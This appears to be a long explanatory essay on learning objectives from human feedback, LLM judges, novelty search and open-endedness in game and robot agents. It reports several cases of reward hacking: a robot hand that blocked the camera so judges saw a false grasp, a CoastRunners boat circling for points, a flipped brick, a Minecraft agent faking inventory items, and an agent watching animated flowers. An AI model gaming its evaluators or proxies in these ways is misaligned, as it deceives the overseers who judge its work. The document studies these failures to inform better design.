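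A group can fail the conditions even when each member meets them. Suppose one judge ranks the players A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no reward can represent them. The judges could avoid the cycle by giving marks and adding them up, but they would first have to agree on how much each judge's marks should count.

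## The case for leaving the objective to human judgement

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. According to the third view, designers should therefore stop trying to write the objective down. The agent should learn it from people's judgements and remain uncertain about what it has learned.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short videos and picked the better one about 900 times, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation and gave a bonus for height. The robot trained with the formula also did a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

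Rohin Shah, a computer scientist who helped organise the Minecraft competition with the scenic waterfall, applies the idea to AI systems in general. Because the objectives designers write down are usually flawed, Shah suggests building systems that keep learning the objective from people.

An agent's uncertainty about what a player wants can give it a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a player asks an agent to build a house, and an old well stands on the best site. The agent is 80 per cent sure that the player doesn't care about the well. Removing it gains 1 point if the agent is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, so the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Leaving the well alone is worth nothing, and asking first subtracts 0.1 points. If the agent asks, and removes the well only if the player doesn't care about it, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7. An agent that treated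 its best guess as certain would remove the well without asking, expecting to gain 1 point. But uncertainty helps only if the agent has considered that the player might care about the well.

### From two clips to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method that taught the robot its backflip. It has four steps:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the program takes clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour.
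2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to give each moment a reward, so that the clips people prefer tend to have higher totals.
4. A standard learning algorithm trains the agent to get as much of this predicted reward as possible.

These steps run in parallel, so the person keeps judging new behaviour as the agent changes. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

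*P* = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(*R*₂ − *R*₁)]

If the totals are 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the model's probability that the person picks the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total penalty over all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers 0.88 to 0.84 and limits the effect of a careless answer.

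The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction as 3 and 1, so the comparisons show which clip is better but not whether either is good.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on eight simulated robot tasks, although the agent never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed. In *Q\*bert*, the agent failed to beat the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. The researchers also taught an agent to keep level with the other cars in *Enduro*, which the game doesn't reward.

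Experiments by Christiano and colleagues support Shah's advice to keep learning from people. When they collected people's comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. People who were still making comparisons could have ranked those rallies lower.

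But the method makes only limited use of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues train several reward models and ask people about the clips on which the models disagree most. Choosing clips this way made performance worse in some tasks. The agent maximises the average of the models' rewards, so it gains nothing by being more cautious when they disagree.

### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward function

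The robot tasks and Atari games already had reward functions, so researchers could check the results. But these environments are a poor test of whether an agent can learn what people want, because they often allow only a few reasonable goals. In *Pong*, as Shah points out, you either hit the ball back or lose the point. *BEDD* adds that in some Atari games, anything but the intended play kills the character, so an agent driven only by curiosity can do well.

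The organisers of the BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, therefore chose Minecraft, where players pursue many different goals. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they based the tasks on concepts that a program can't easily identify, because designers often face the same difficulty in the real world. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reproduce the instructions for the four tasks, which come down to the following:

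| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then stop where the view of it is scenic | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| House | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then give a tour of it | 12 minutes |

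In 2022 the judges who compared the agents' videos also had to explain each choice in writing. The organisers threw out 417 poor answers, which left 3,049 comparisons by 65 people.

In 2021, ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The top three were well ahead of the rest but so close together that Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging might have changed their order. Team KAIROS won with an average of 0.67, ahead of obsidian with 0.61, because its waterfall score of 2.81 was far higher than anyone else's. KAIROS would have come fourth on the average of the other three tasks. Even with human judges for each task, someone still had to choose how much weight to give each task.

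The 2022 scores show how far the agents were from skilled players:

| Entry in 2022 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline, which imitated human players | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The human experts were two of the researchers behind *BEDD*, so they probably knew the tasks better than most players. The agents were also older and much weaker than those of 2026.

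The winning team, GoUp, wrote scripts for the parts of each task that people could turn into code, and trained image detectors to find things like caves, animals and flat ground. It did not rely on learning the objective from comparisons. KAIROS and KABasalt tried to learn a reward from human preferences, and both scored slightly below the baseline. The competition's advisers still gave them research prizes for their ideas.

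NotYourRL, a team in the 2021 competition, built a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on every task, but training with it did not visibly improve the agent. The team left the reward model out and came third with an agent that imitated human players. The result shows that a reward model can be good at picking the preferred clip and still do little to improve an agent. It isn't evidence against real human feedback, because the team had saved time by generating the preferences automatically, always ranking human clips above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones.

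The competitions are good evidence that people can judge tasks without an exact definition, since the judges' choices clearly separated the experts from the agents and the agents from random play. They are weaker evidence that agents can learn the objective from those choices. The rules allowed only four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback to train agents for all four tasks, so more computing or feedback might have helped.

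*BEDD* releases the 2022 comparisons along with 13,928 videos of people attempting the tasks. The videos total 361 hours and contain 26 million pairs of an image and the player's action. Judges also answered more specific questions, which can reveal differences an overall verdict doesn't show. GoUp's agent, for instance, made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human experts', but was worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture.

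### When a model does the judging

The 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours of human work. *MCU* (2025) replaces the human judge with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read text and images. For each task, GPT-4o first writes a rubric that covers progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. It then looks at one in every thirty frames from a video of the attempt, cites evidence for each criterion and gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

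The headline result, 91.5 per cent agreement with human raters, is an average F1 score, which combines how often the judge's picks are right with how many of the right picks it finds. The researchers calculated it from 236 pairs of videos, after removing every pair that people had called a tie or rated as "both are bad", so it covers only cases in which people had a clear preference. In BASALT's 2022 judging, by comparison, people called 37 per cent of all pairs a draw.

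The average also hides differences between types of task. In *MCU*, the judge scores 100 for survival and exploration but only 62 for crafting, where small details matter.

When people and the model rated single videos instead of comparing two, their scores had a correlation of 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two people rating the same video also agreed less about creativity (0.69) than about progress (0.83). A better model could therefore close only a small part of the gap, because people themselves disagree about what is creative.

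A rubric can also provide the reward in training, and *MCU*'s software allows this. Shah had argued that a task with no usable reward function can't have automatic evaluation either, because anyone could turn the evaluation into a reward. Once someone uses *MCU*'s rubric as a reward, it becomes a proxy. The designer has to decide how to weight the six scores, and the agent may learn to do things that look good in the sampled frames.

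The agreement figures don't show how well the judge would withstand this, since they don't come from agents trained to maximise its scores. Researchers could test the judge by training an agent on its scores and asking people to rate the agent's behaviour at regular intervals. If the judge's scores kept rising after the human ratings levelled off, the agent would probably be exploiting the judge.

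Model judges can also reward the wrong thing without any such training. In the island experiment, an agent could get a higher score for play just by doing more.

### An unstated goal in ARC-AGI-3

An agent can sometimes work out an unstated goal without a human judge. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games. At each step, the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions. It gets no rules, stated goal or reward for partial progress (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The same paper, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describes a system in which a model writes its theory of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan.

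*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another agent that tests its guesses with a few actions at a time. The agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out.

The agent isn't told the goal, but the designers know it, and a program can check whether the agent has completed a level. The official score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need when they first see the game. An agent scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

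The best verified score for a leading model rose from 0.51 per cent at launch to 7.78 per cent in July. Part of the later improvement came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this gain to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the newer Provider Adapter score and the result of the year's competition. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores for the Standard set-up in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

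| System | Set-up | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Standard | 70.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Provider Adapter | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | Standard | 79 |
| Tufa Labs, competition winner, December | Competition entry that can run offline | 72.56 |
| Frieder's agent, December | Open model on one graphics processor for nine hours, public leaderboard | 75.56 |

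AI agents can now work out unstated goals in unfamiliar games, but that ability isn't enough to judge which waterfall is more beautiful. An agent that guesses the goal wrongly in ARC-AGI-3 will eventually find that the level doesn't end. Nothing in Minecraft shows an agent that its waterfall is ugly, so the evidence has to come from people. Those people may have good reasons for preferring different waterfalls, whereas there is only one right answer about whether an ARC-AGI-3 level is complete.

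### The robot that only looked successful

Human judgement depends on what people can see. In one experiment with the comparison method, a robot was supposed to grasp an object while people watched through a single camera. The robot learned to hold its hand where it blocked the camera's view of the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

Dharna and colleagues argue that when human judgement supplies the reward, training can change what the judge sees without teaching the intended skill. One robot learned to put its hand in front of an object instead of picking it up. The robot need not have intended to fool anyone, because the judges approved of anything that looked like a grasp, and this was easier than a real one.

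DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, which describes the same research, replies that people can spot and correct undesired behaviour because they keep giving feedback. That would work for the endless *Pong* rallies, which anyone can see are pointless, but not for the false grasp if every new video looks right. In OpenAI's account, the researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A second camera or a touch sensor might also have worked.

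This is a good answer for a robot hand, but somebody first had to notice the problem and work out what the judges were missing. That is harder when an agent has written a long program or managed a project for a month, because a judge can examine only part of the work. The third view is therefore most convincing for behaviour that people can inspect thoroughly.

### Judges who disagree

Another objection is that "human judgement" may not be a single thing for an agent to learn. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer a fast Minecraft run and 40 per cent prefer a carefully made building. The logistic formula fits these choices by giving the fast run a reward 0.41 higher, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.41) is about 0.6. An agent that maximises this reward will choose the fast run every time, so the other 40 per cent will never get a building.

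The model would learn the same difference from a single judge who preferred the fast run but made many mistakes. In that case, treating the 40 per cent as noise would be right. We can't tell from the comparisons alone whether they came from a careless judge or from two groups who want different things.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as they did with the three judges who ranked players A, B and C in different orders. The formula then fits best when it gives all three players equal rewards, which predicts an even split on every pair, although the judges divide two to one.

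Christiano and colleagues also leave out of the data any pair of clips that people mark as impossible to compare. The reward model will still give each of those clips a number, so it will either rank them or treat them as equal.

Defenders of human judgement can reply that these are faults in how designers combine people's answers. Designers could record who made each judgement, fit a separate reward model for each group, and have the agent ask which one applies. This works well when the agent serves one person, because it can follow that person's taste. When it serves a village, the designer needs a rule for settling conflicts, such as a vote or taking turns. People can judge that rule too, but designers can't derive it from comparisons between waterfalls, however many they collect.

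Some disagreement also comes from poor instructions or careless work. Milani and colleagues report that the share of draws fell from 80 per cent in 2021 to between 28 and 44 per cent in 2022, depending on the task, and suggest that switching from hired contractors to online workers may explain the change. Before concluding that people's values conflict, researchers should check whether judges give the same answer when they see a pair again, and whether they still disagree after explaining their reasons to each other.

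### Preferences that form while watching

The comparison method assumes that people already have a preference for the reward model to learn, but they may form one only when they see what is possible. A judge might begin by choosing the tallest waterfall, then see one at sunset and start to care about the light. Similarly, the *Ocarina of Time* runners did not have to decide whether Gate Skip was legal until someone performed it.

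Christiano and colleagues fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, so a judge's early choices still count after the judge has changed their mind. The model learns a compromise between the old preferences and the new ones. Designers could give recent choices more weight or show judges some of the earlier pairs again.

Asking people again what they prefer is enough if they are simply learning more about what they like, but it is less satisfactory if the agent has changed their taste. An agent that mostly shows people tall waterfalls might lead them to prefer tall waterfalls, and then get high rewards for building them. Asking again would confirm the new preference without showing whether people would have chosen it after seeing a wider range. Designers could compare their judgements with those of a second group who had seen more varied examples. If the two groups wanted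 different things, the designers would still have to decide which group's judgement to use.

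## Whether novelty and interestingness can be measured without being gamed

Novelty search doesn't measure progress towards a goal, but it still selects for a high novelty score. Novelty is only a rough substitute for interestingness, so an agent could raise its score without doing anything interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2023) warns that an agent might exploit a novelty measure by producing many trivial solutions that differ only on the surface.

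### The agent that watched the flowers

In *Pokémon Red*, a Nintendo role-playing game, the player walks between towns, catches creatures and fights battles with them. A learning agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward, such as a badge for beating a gym leader. The programmer Peter Whidden therefore rewarded an agent for seeing new screens. Dharna and colleagues publish Whidden's account of how the score worked:

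1. The program shrank the current screen to a smaller picture.
2. It searched an index of earlier screens for a close match.
3. If it found no match within a set threshold, it rewarded the agent and added the new picture to the index.

At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left the starting room. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked around.

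Each screen earned a reward only once, because it was then in the index. The animation kept producing rewards because its parts combined into new screens. Suppose the water has four positions, the flowers have four, and each of two people can stand in any of 20 places. That makes 4 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 6,400 possible screens without the agent taking a step. Many of these would be too similar to earn a reward, but collecting the rest was much easier than finding the way to the next town.

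Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. To use invented figures again, if the animation changes at most 5 per cent of the picture and a new street changes 40 per cent, a threshold of 2 per cent rewards both, while a threshold of 10 per cent rewards only the street. But a higher threshold also leaves some small but important changes unrewarded, such as the removal of a little tree that blocks the path.

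Whidden's second version of the code, in PWhiddy's *PokemonRedExperiments*, rewards new map coordinates instead of new screens. Flowers can't change the player's coordinates, so watching them earns nothing. This version reaches Cerulean, the city with the second gym, which the earlier agent had not found after 50,000 hours of play, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*. Whidden made other changes at the same time, so the new reward may not be the only reason the agent got further.

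The agent also ran away from every battle when it was rewarded only for seeing new things, GamesRadar reports. Whidden had to add a second reward, based on levels, to make fighting worthwhile.

### Noisy televisions and the choice of features

Researchers call the general difficulty the noisy-TV problem. In one example, an agent explores a building and earns reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. One room contains a television showing random static. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it earns more reward by watching television than by exploring.

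Dharna and colleagues attribute the flower-watching to three conditions: the reward favoured novelty, the game contained random animation, and the agent saw raw pixels. An agent that registered only "flowers are present" would not have kept watching them. But they warn that richer observations may only move the problem, because the agent can look for new ways to trigger novelty in what it observes. If it sees a list of objects, for instance, it might endlessly rearrange them.

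Other formulas for novelty have the same weakness to different degrees. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a method in which one neural network is trained to predict the output of another, whose connections are random and fixed. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens, so those screens earn more reward. The method worked well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, where the agent sometimes found all 24 rooms of the first level. Unfamiliar screens are a good guide to progress in that game because progress means reaching new rooms, but in *Pokémon Red* some unfamiliar screens show only flowers in a new arrangement.

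An alternative is to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions or skills. Static then earns nothing, because watching it never makes the next picture easier to predict. But an agent can still earn reward by learning one trivial skill after another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns, each new and learnable but not worth the agent's time.

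The designer's choice of behaviour characterisation therefore matters as much as the formula. In *Pokémon Red*, each choice has its own blind spots:

| What the program compares | What could earn reward without progress | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with a low threshold | Flowers, water and passers-by | Which of the many changes matter |
| Pixels, with a high threshold | Full-screen menus | A tree gone from the path |
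| Map coordinates | Walking over every square of an empty field | Battles won and items found |

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods look for candidates that are different from one another and good at something. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe a simple one, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges. Every combination of ranges forms a cell.

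The program first places some random candidates in their cells. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the candidate there, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse. Otherwise the program discards the copy.

In this invented example, the features are a robot's height and weight, and performance is its speed in metres per second.

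| Step | Parent | New robot | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Short, light | 2 | Fills an empty cell |
| Start | None | Tall, heavy | 1 | Fills an empty cell |
| 1 | Short, light | Medium, light | 1 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Medium, light | Tall, light | 4 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Tall, heavy | Short, light | 1.5 | Discarded, because the occupant is faster |
| 4 | Tall, light | Short, light | 5 | Replaces the occupant |

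The map now looks like this:

| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Heavy | – | – | 1 |

The fastest robot descends from the slow medium one. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded that ancestor at step 1. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. They also report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than leading search algorithms, though they describe their own experiments as preliminary.

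The grid limits the reward for trivial variation. A thousand robots of almost the same height and weight compete for one cell, and only the fastest stays. When Lehman and Stanley removed the maze's outer wall, novelty search could keep rewarding robots for driving further into empty space, but a grid with fixed edges has a limited number of cells. This also limits open-endedness, because once the program has filled every cell it can reach, it can improve the robots it has but can't add a new kind.

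Adding features makes the map more detailed but soon becomes impractical. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) addresses this by dividing the space into a chosen number of regions. The designer still has to decide which features to include.

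A candidate can also fill a cell in a way the designer did not anticipate. Dharna and colleagues describe a related method that sorted the gaits of a simulated humanoid by how long each foot touched the ground. The researchers had assumed that a robot could not travel with both feet off the ground the whole time. But when they removed a rule that ended the trial after a fall, the robot dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips. Neither the features nor the speed measure ruled this out.

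### Asking a language model what is interesting

OMNI, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, relies on a language model's judgement instead of a formula for interestingness. They reason that people write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should have picked up some of their taste. The system repeats four steps:

1. The program estimates the agent's learning progress on each task by comparing its recent success rate with a slower-moving average. A fall counts as well as a rise, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.
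2. The language model reads which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interesting.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. The agent practises tasks chosen at random in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the agent is making equal progress on "collect wood" and nine repeats, from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood". With learning progress alone, it practises the original task 10 per cent of the time. If the model classifies the repeats as boring, each gets a weight of 0.001 relative to the original, whose share rises to 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.001), or about 99 per cent.

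Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three environments. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that they assumed the agent would always fail. BabyAI has 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions, set in a small grid of rooms. AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks, so GPT-4 also had to propose the tasks and write the conditions for checking them.

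The OMNI paper compared its method with choosing tasks uniformly at random and with following learning progress alone. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
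| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI learned more of the Crafter tasks even when the count included the boring ones, which it rarely practised. It also performed almost as well as a version in which the researchers specified which tasks were interesting. But they had defined boring tasks as repeats, combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. The results therefore show that a language model can identify redundant tasks, which would be enough to prevent the silverware problem, but not that it can identify an unfamiliar idea that will matter later.

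The kitchen experiment comes closer to answering that question, but some of OMNI's advantage there probably comes from easier tasks rather than more interesting ones. The comparison methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, while GPT-4 proposed tasks that suited the agent's current skills.

Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), also writes the environments. It starts with three task descriptions. A language model reads several similar tasks from an archive, including ones the simulated robot has failed, and proposes a new task. A model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. The program compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, the robot trains on the new task, starting from the skills it learned on the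 most similar task it has solved. If the robot fails, the program can revise the task, for example by removing obstacles.

In a run of 200 iterations, the tasks spread from crossing bridges to kicking balls at moving targets and delivering objects. The researchers did not train any robots in this run and assumed that every task was solvable, but they did train robots in five shorter runs. In one, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness check rejected one more.

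Faldor and colleagues then removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks. Each change significantly reduced the variety of tasks. Each also reduced the count of new tasks that the robots solved and a language model rated as interesting. That count partly repeats the system's own method of selecting tasks, so a task that language models rate as interesting but people find boring could pass both. The test of whether the robots had solved a task also agreed with 50 human participants only 72.7 per cent of the time. The result for variety is more independent because it came from sorting the tasks into a grid by their text and code, though small differences in wording could place two similar tasks in different cells.

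### A definition that depends on the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system is open-ended to a particular observer if that observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable. A mouse might find a series of new aircraft designs novel but couldn't learn from them. An engineering student could learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new.

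The observer watches the sequence, learns from it and tries to predict what comes later. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later item *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

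In other words, if the observer stopped learning today, there would always be something still more surprising to come, but seeing more of the sequence always makes the later items less surprising. These invented errors fit both conditions:

| Items seen | Error on item 3 | Error on item 4 | Error on item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

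A television that shows uniform static fails the test because the observer can learn the probabilities behind the static, after which later pictures are no more surprising on average than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

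A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses stops being open-ended once the observer has learned its strategy, because later games are no harder to predict than earlier ones and so are not novel. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about reading every Wikipedia article on a narrow subject, which stops being open-ended when the reader has understood them all. The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. Nintendo finished *Ocarina of Time* in 1998, but its players kept finding routes that surprised other players, who could then learn them.

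No observer can watch forever, so Hughes and colleagues count a system as open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

The definition excludes random noise without a list of special cases. It doesn't settle what is interesting, because the observer chooses how to measure the error. An observer who counts wrong digits might find a series of ever longer multiplication problems open-ended until they had mastered the method. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and say that the interesting features are the ones the observer decides are useful to learn about. They require the observer to fix the measure in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produces, invent a more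 satisfying sequence and credit the system with it. But people's interests change as they watch, and a fixed measure can't reflect those changes.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) proposes a more specific measure, in which something is interesting if an observer can expect to find more patterns by studying it. Finding a pattern lets the observer describe the same data more briefly. For example, "01" repeated 500 times takes much less space to describe than a thousand separate digits. Static isn't interesting by this measure because it has no patterns, and neither is a fully understood game, because the observer has already found them all. But the observer must predict whether there are more patterns to find before studying something, and that prediction can be wrong.

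### How well a language model's taste holds up

A language model used as the observer should make judgements that resemble people's and remain useful over a long run. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' judgements resemble people's on competition mathematics problems. They asked 63 people to rate ten problems each for interest and difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with those of 12 language models.

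The models' average ratings were broadly similar to people's. Agreement, measured as R² (where 1 is a perfect match), ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Agreement between two halves of the human group was 0.72, so the best models matched people about as closely as people matched one another.

The models were much worse at reproducing the variety of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. This distance was 9.5 between two halves of the human group, 12.4 between people and the closest model, and 21.2 between people and GPT-5. The reasoning models' ratings of interest also tracked difficulty closely, with an R² of at least 0.9, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A system relying on one of these models could favour hard problems and neglect simple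 ones that some people love.

Combining models brought their ratings closer to the human spread, and a pool of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 came closest. When the researchers chose pools on some problems and tested them on others, the distance from the human spread was about 9.1. Adding more models tended to make the match worse, probably because models from the same family give similar answers. Stronger models have appeared since, and these one-off ratings can't show whether a model's taste narrows as it keeps choosing.

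*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that set its own goals during long runs in an open-ended environment. It generated the same tasks repeatedly, depended heavily on the wording of its prompt and often failed to identify what was worth storing. The paper attributes these faults to training that prepares models to solve a given problem in a single run, and proposes training them to choose goals as well.

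*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning problems for which people had won medals. The agents' solutions were more unusual than the medallists' but performed worse. On most tasks, the agents also became less creative over nine episodes relative to their own earlier work. After finding an unusual approach, they usually refined it, which made it less novel without improving the results in proportion. In the 12 cases where an agent switched to a fundamentally different approach, novelty still fell in nine and the results improved only slightly. The study concludes that the agents could not reliably tell a promising new approach from a dead end.

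*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) offers one explanation. It argues that current language-model agents explore by drawing varied outputs from a model whose knowledge of the environment stays the same. This variety is eventually limited by what is already likely under the model. Notes can supply some of the missing learning, as they did in the island experiment. Training the model on its own output is riskier, because doing so naively leads to model collapse, in which the output degrades over successive rounds.

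### Where each repair moves the problem

A novelty score is therefore a proxy too, and none of these repairs makes it anything else. They remove particular ways of gaming it and leave a different judgement exposed:

| Repair | What it prevents | What remains open to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold or different features | Reward for a known distraction | The new list of features |
| Learning progress | Endless reward for random noise | Easy skills that nobody needs |
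| MAP-Elites | Near-copies filling the archive | The features and the performance measure |
| OMNI | Practice on obvious repeats | The language model's taste |

How much this matters depends on what is rewarded in training. Whidden's agent was rewarded directly for its novelty score, so any weakness in the score could shape its behaviour. OMNI's agent is rewarded for completing tasks, so it gains nothing by making them look interesting. The risk is greater if someone trains the task generator to produce tasks that the language model rates as interesting. Zhang and colleagues expect such training to eventually make the model a poor judge of what is interesting, and suggest updating it with new human ratings.

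That would bring back human judgement, which is hard to learn because people disagree and their tastes change. A single agreed ranking of what is interesting would have the same problem as any other single metric, but a search doesn't need one. It can keep some of what each judge values, as MAP-Elites keeps the best robot in each cell, and people can decide later which discoveries were worth having.

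## When an exploit is a discovery and when it is a failure

Speedrunners of *Ocarina of Time* can use an unintended exploit called Reverse Bottle Adventure to put items in Link's inventory without finding them, and their runs still count in categories that allow glitches. An AI agent playing *Minecraft* also learned an unintended way to add items it hadn't earned to its inventory, but the agent's developers treated this as a failure.

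The Minecraft agent's trick was a case of reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. Krakovna's team places this on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions as AlphaGo's Move 37, and admits that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

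### High scores that missed the goal

Most people think the aim of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to maximise those points. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. It also scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally. The researchers had included the game in a test of racing ability because they assumed a good score would mean finishing the race.

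The goal of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is to fetch an amulet from the depths and escape with it. If the character dies, the player has to start again in a new dungeon. Winning is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper.

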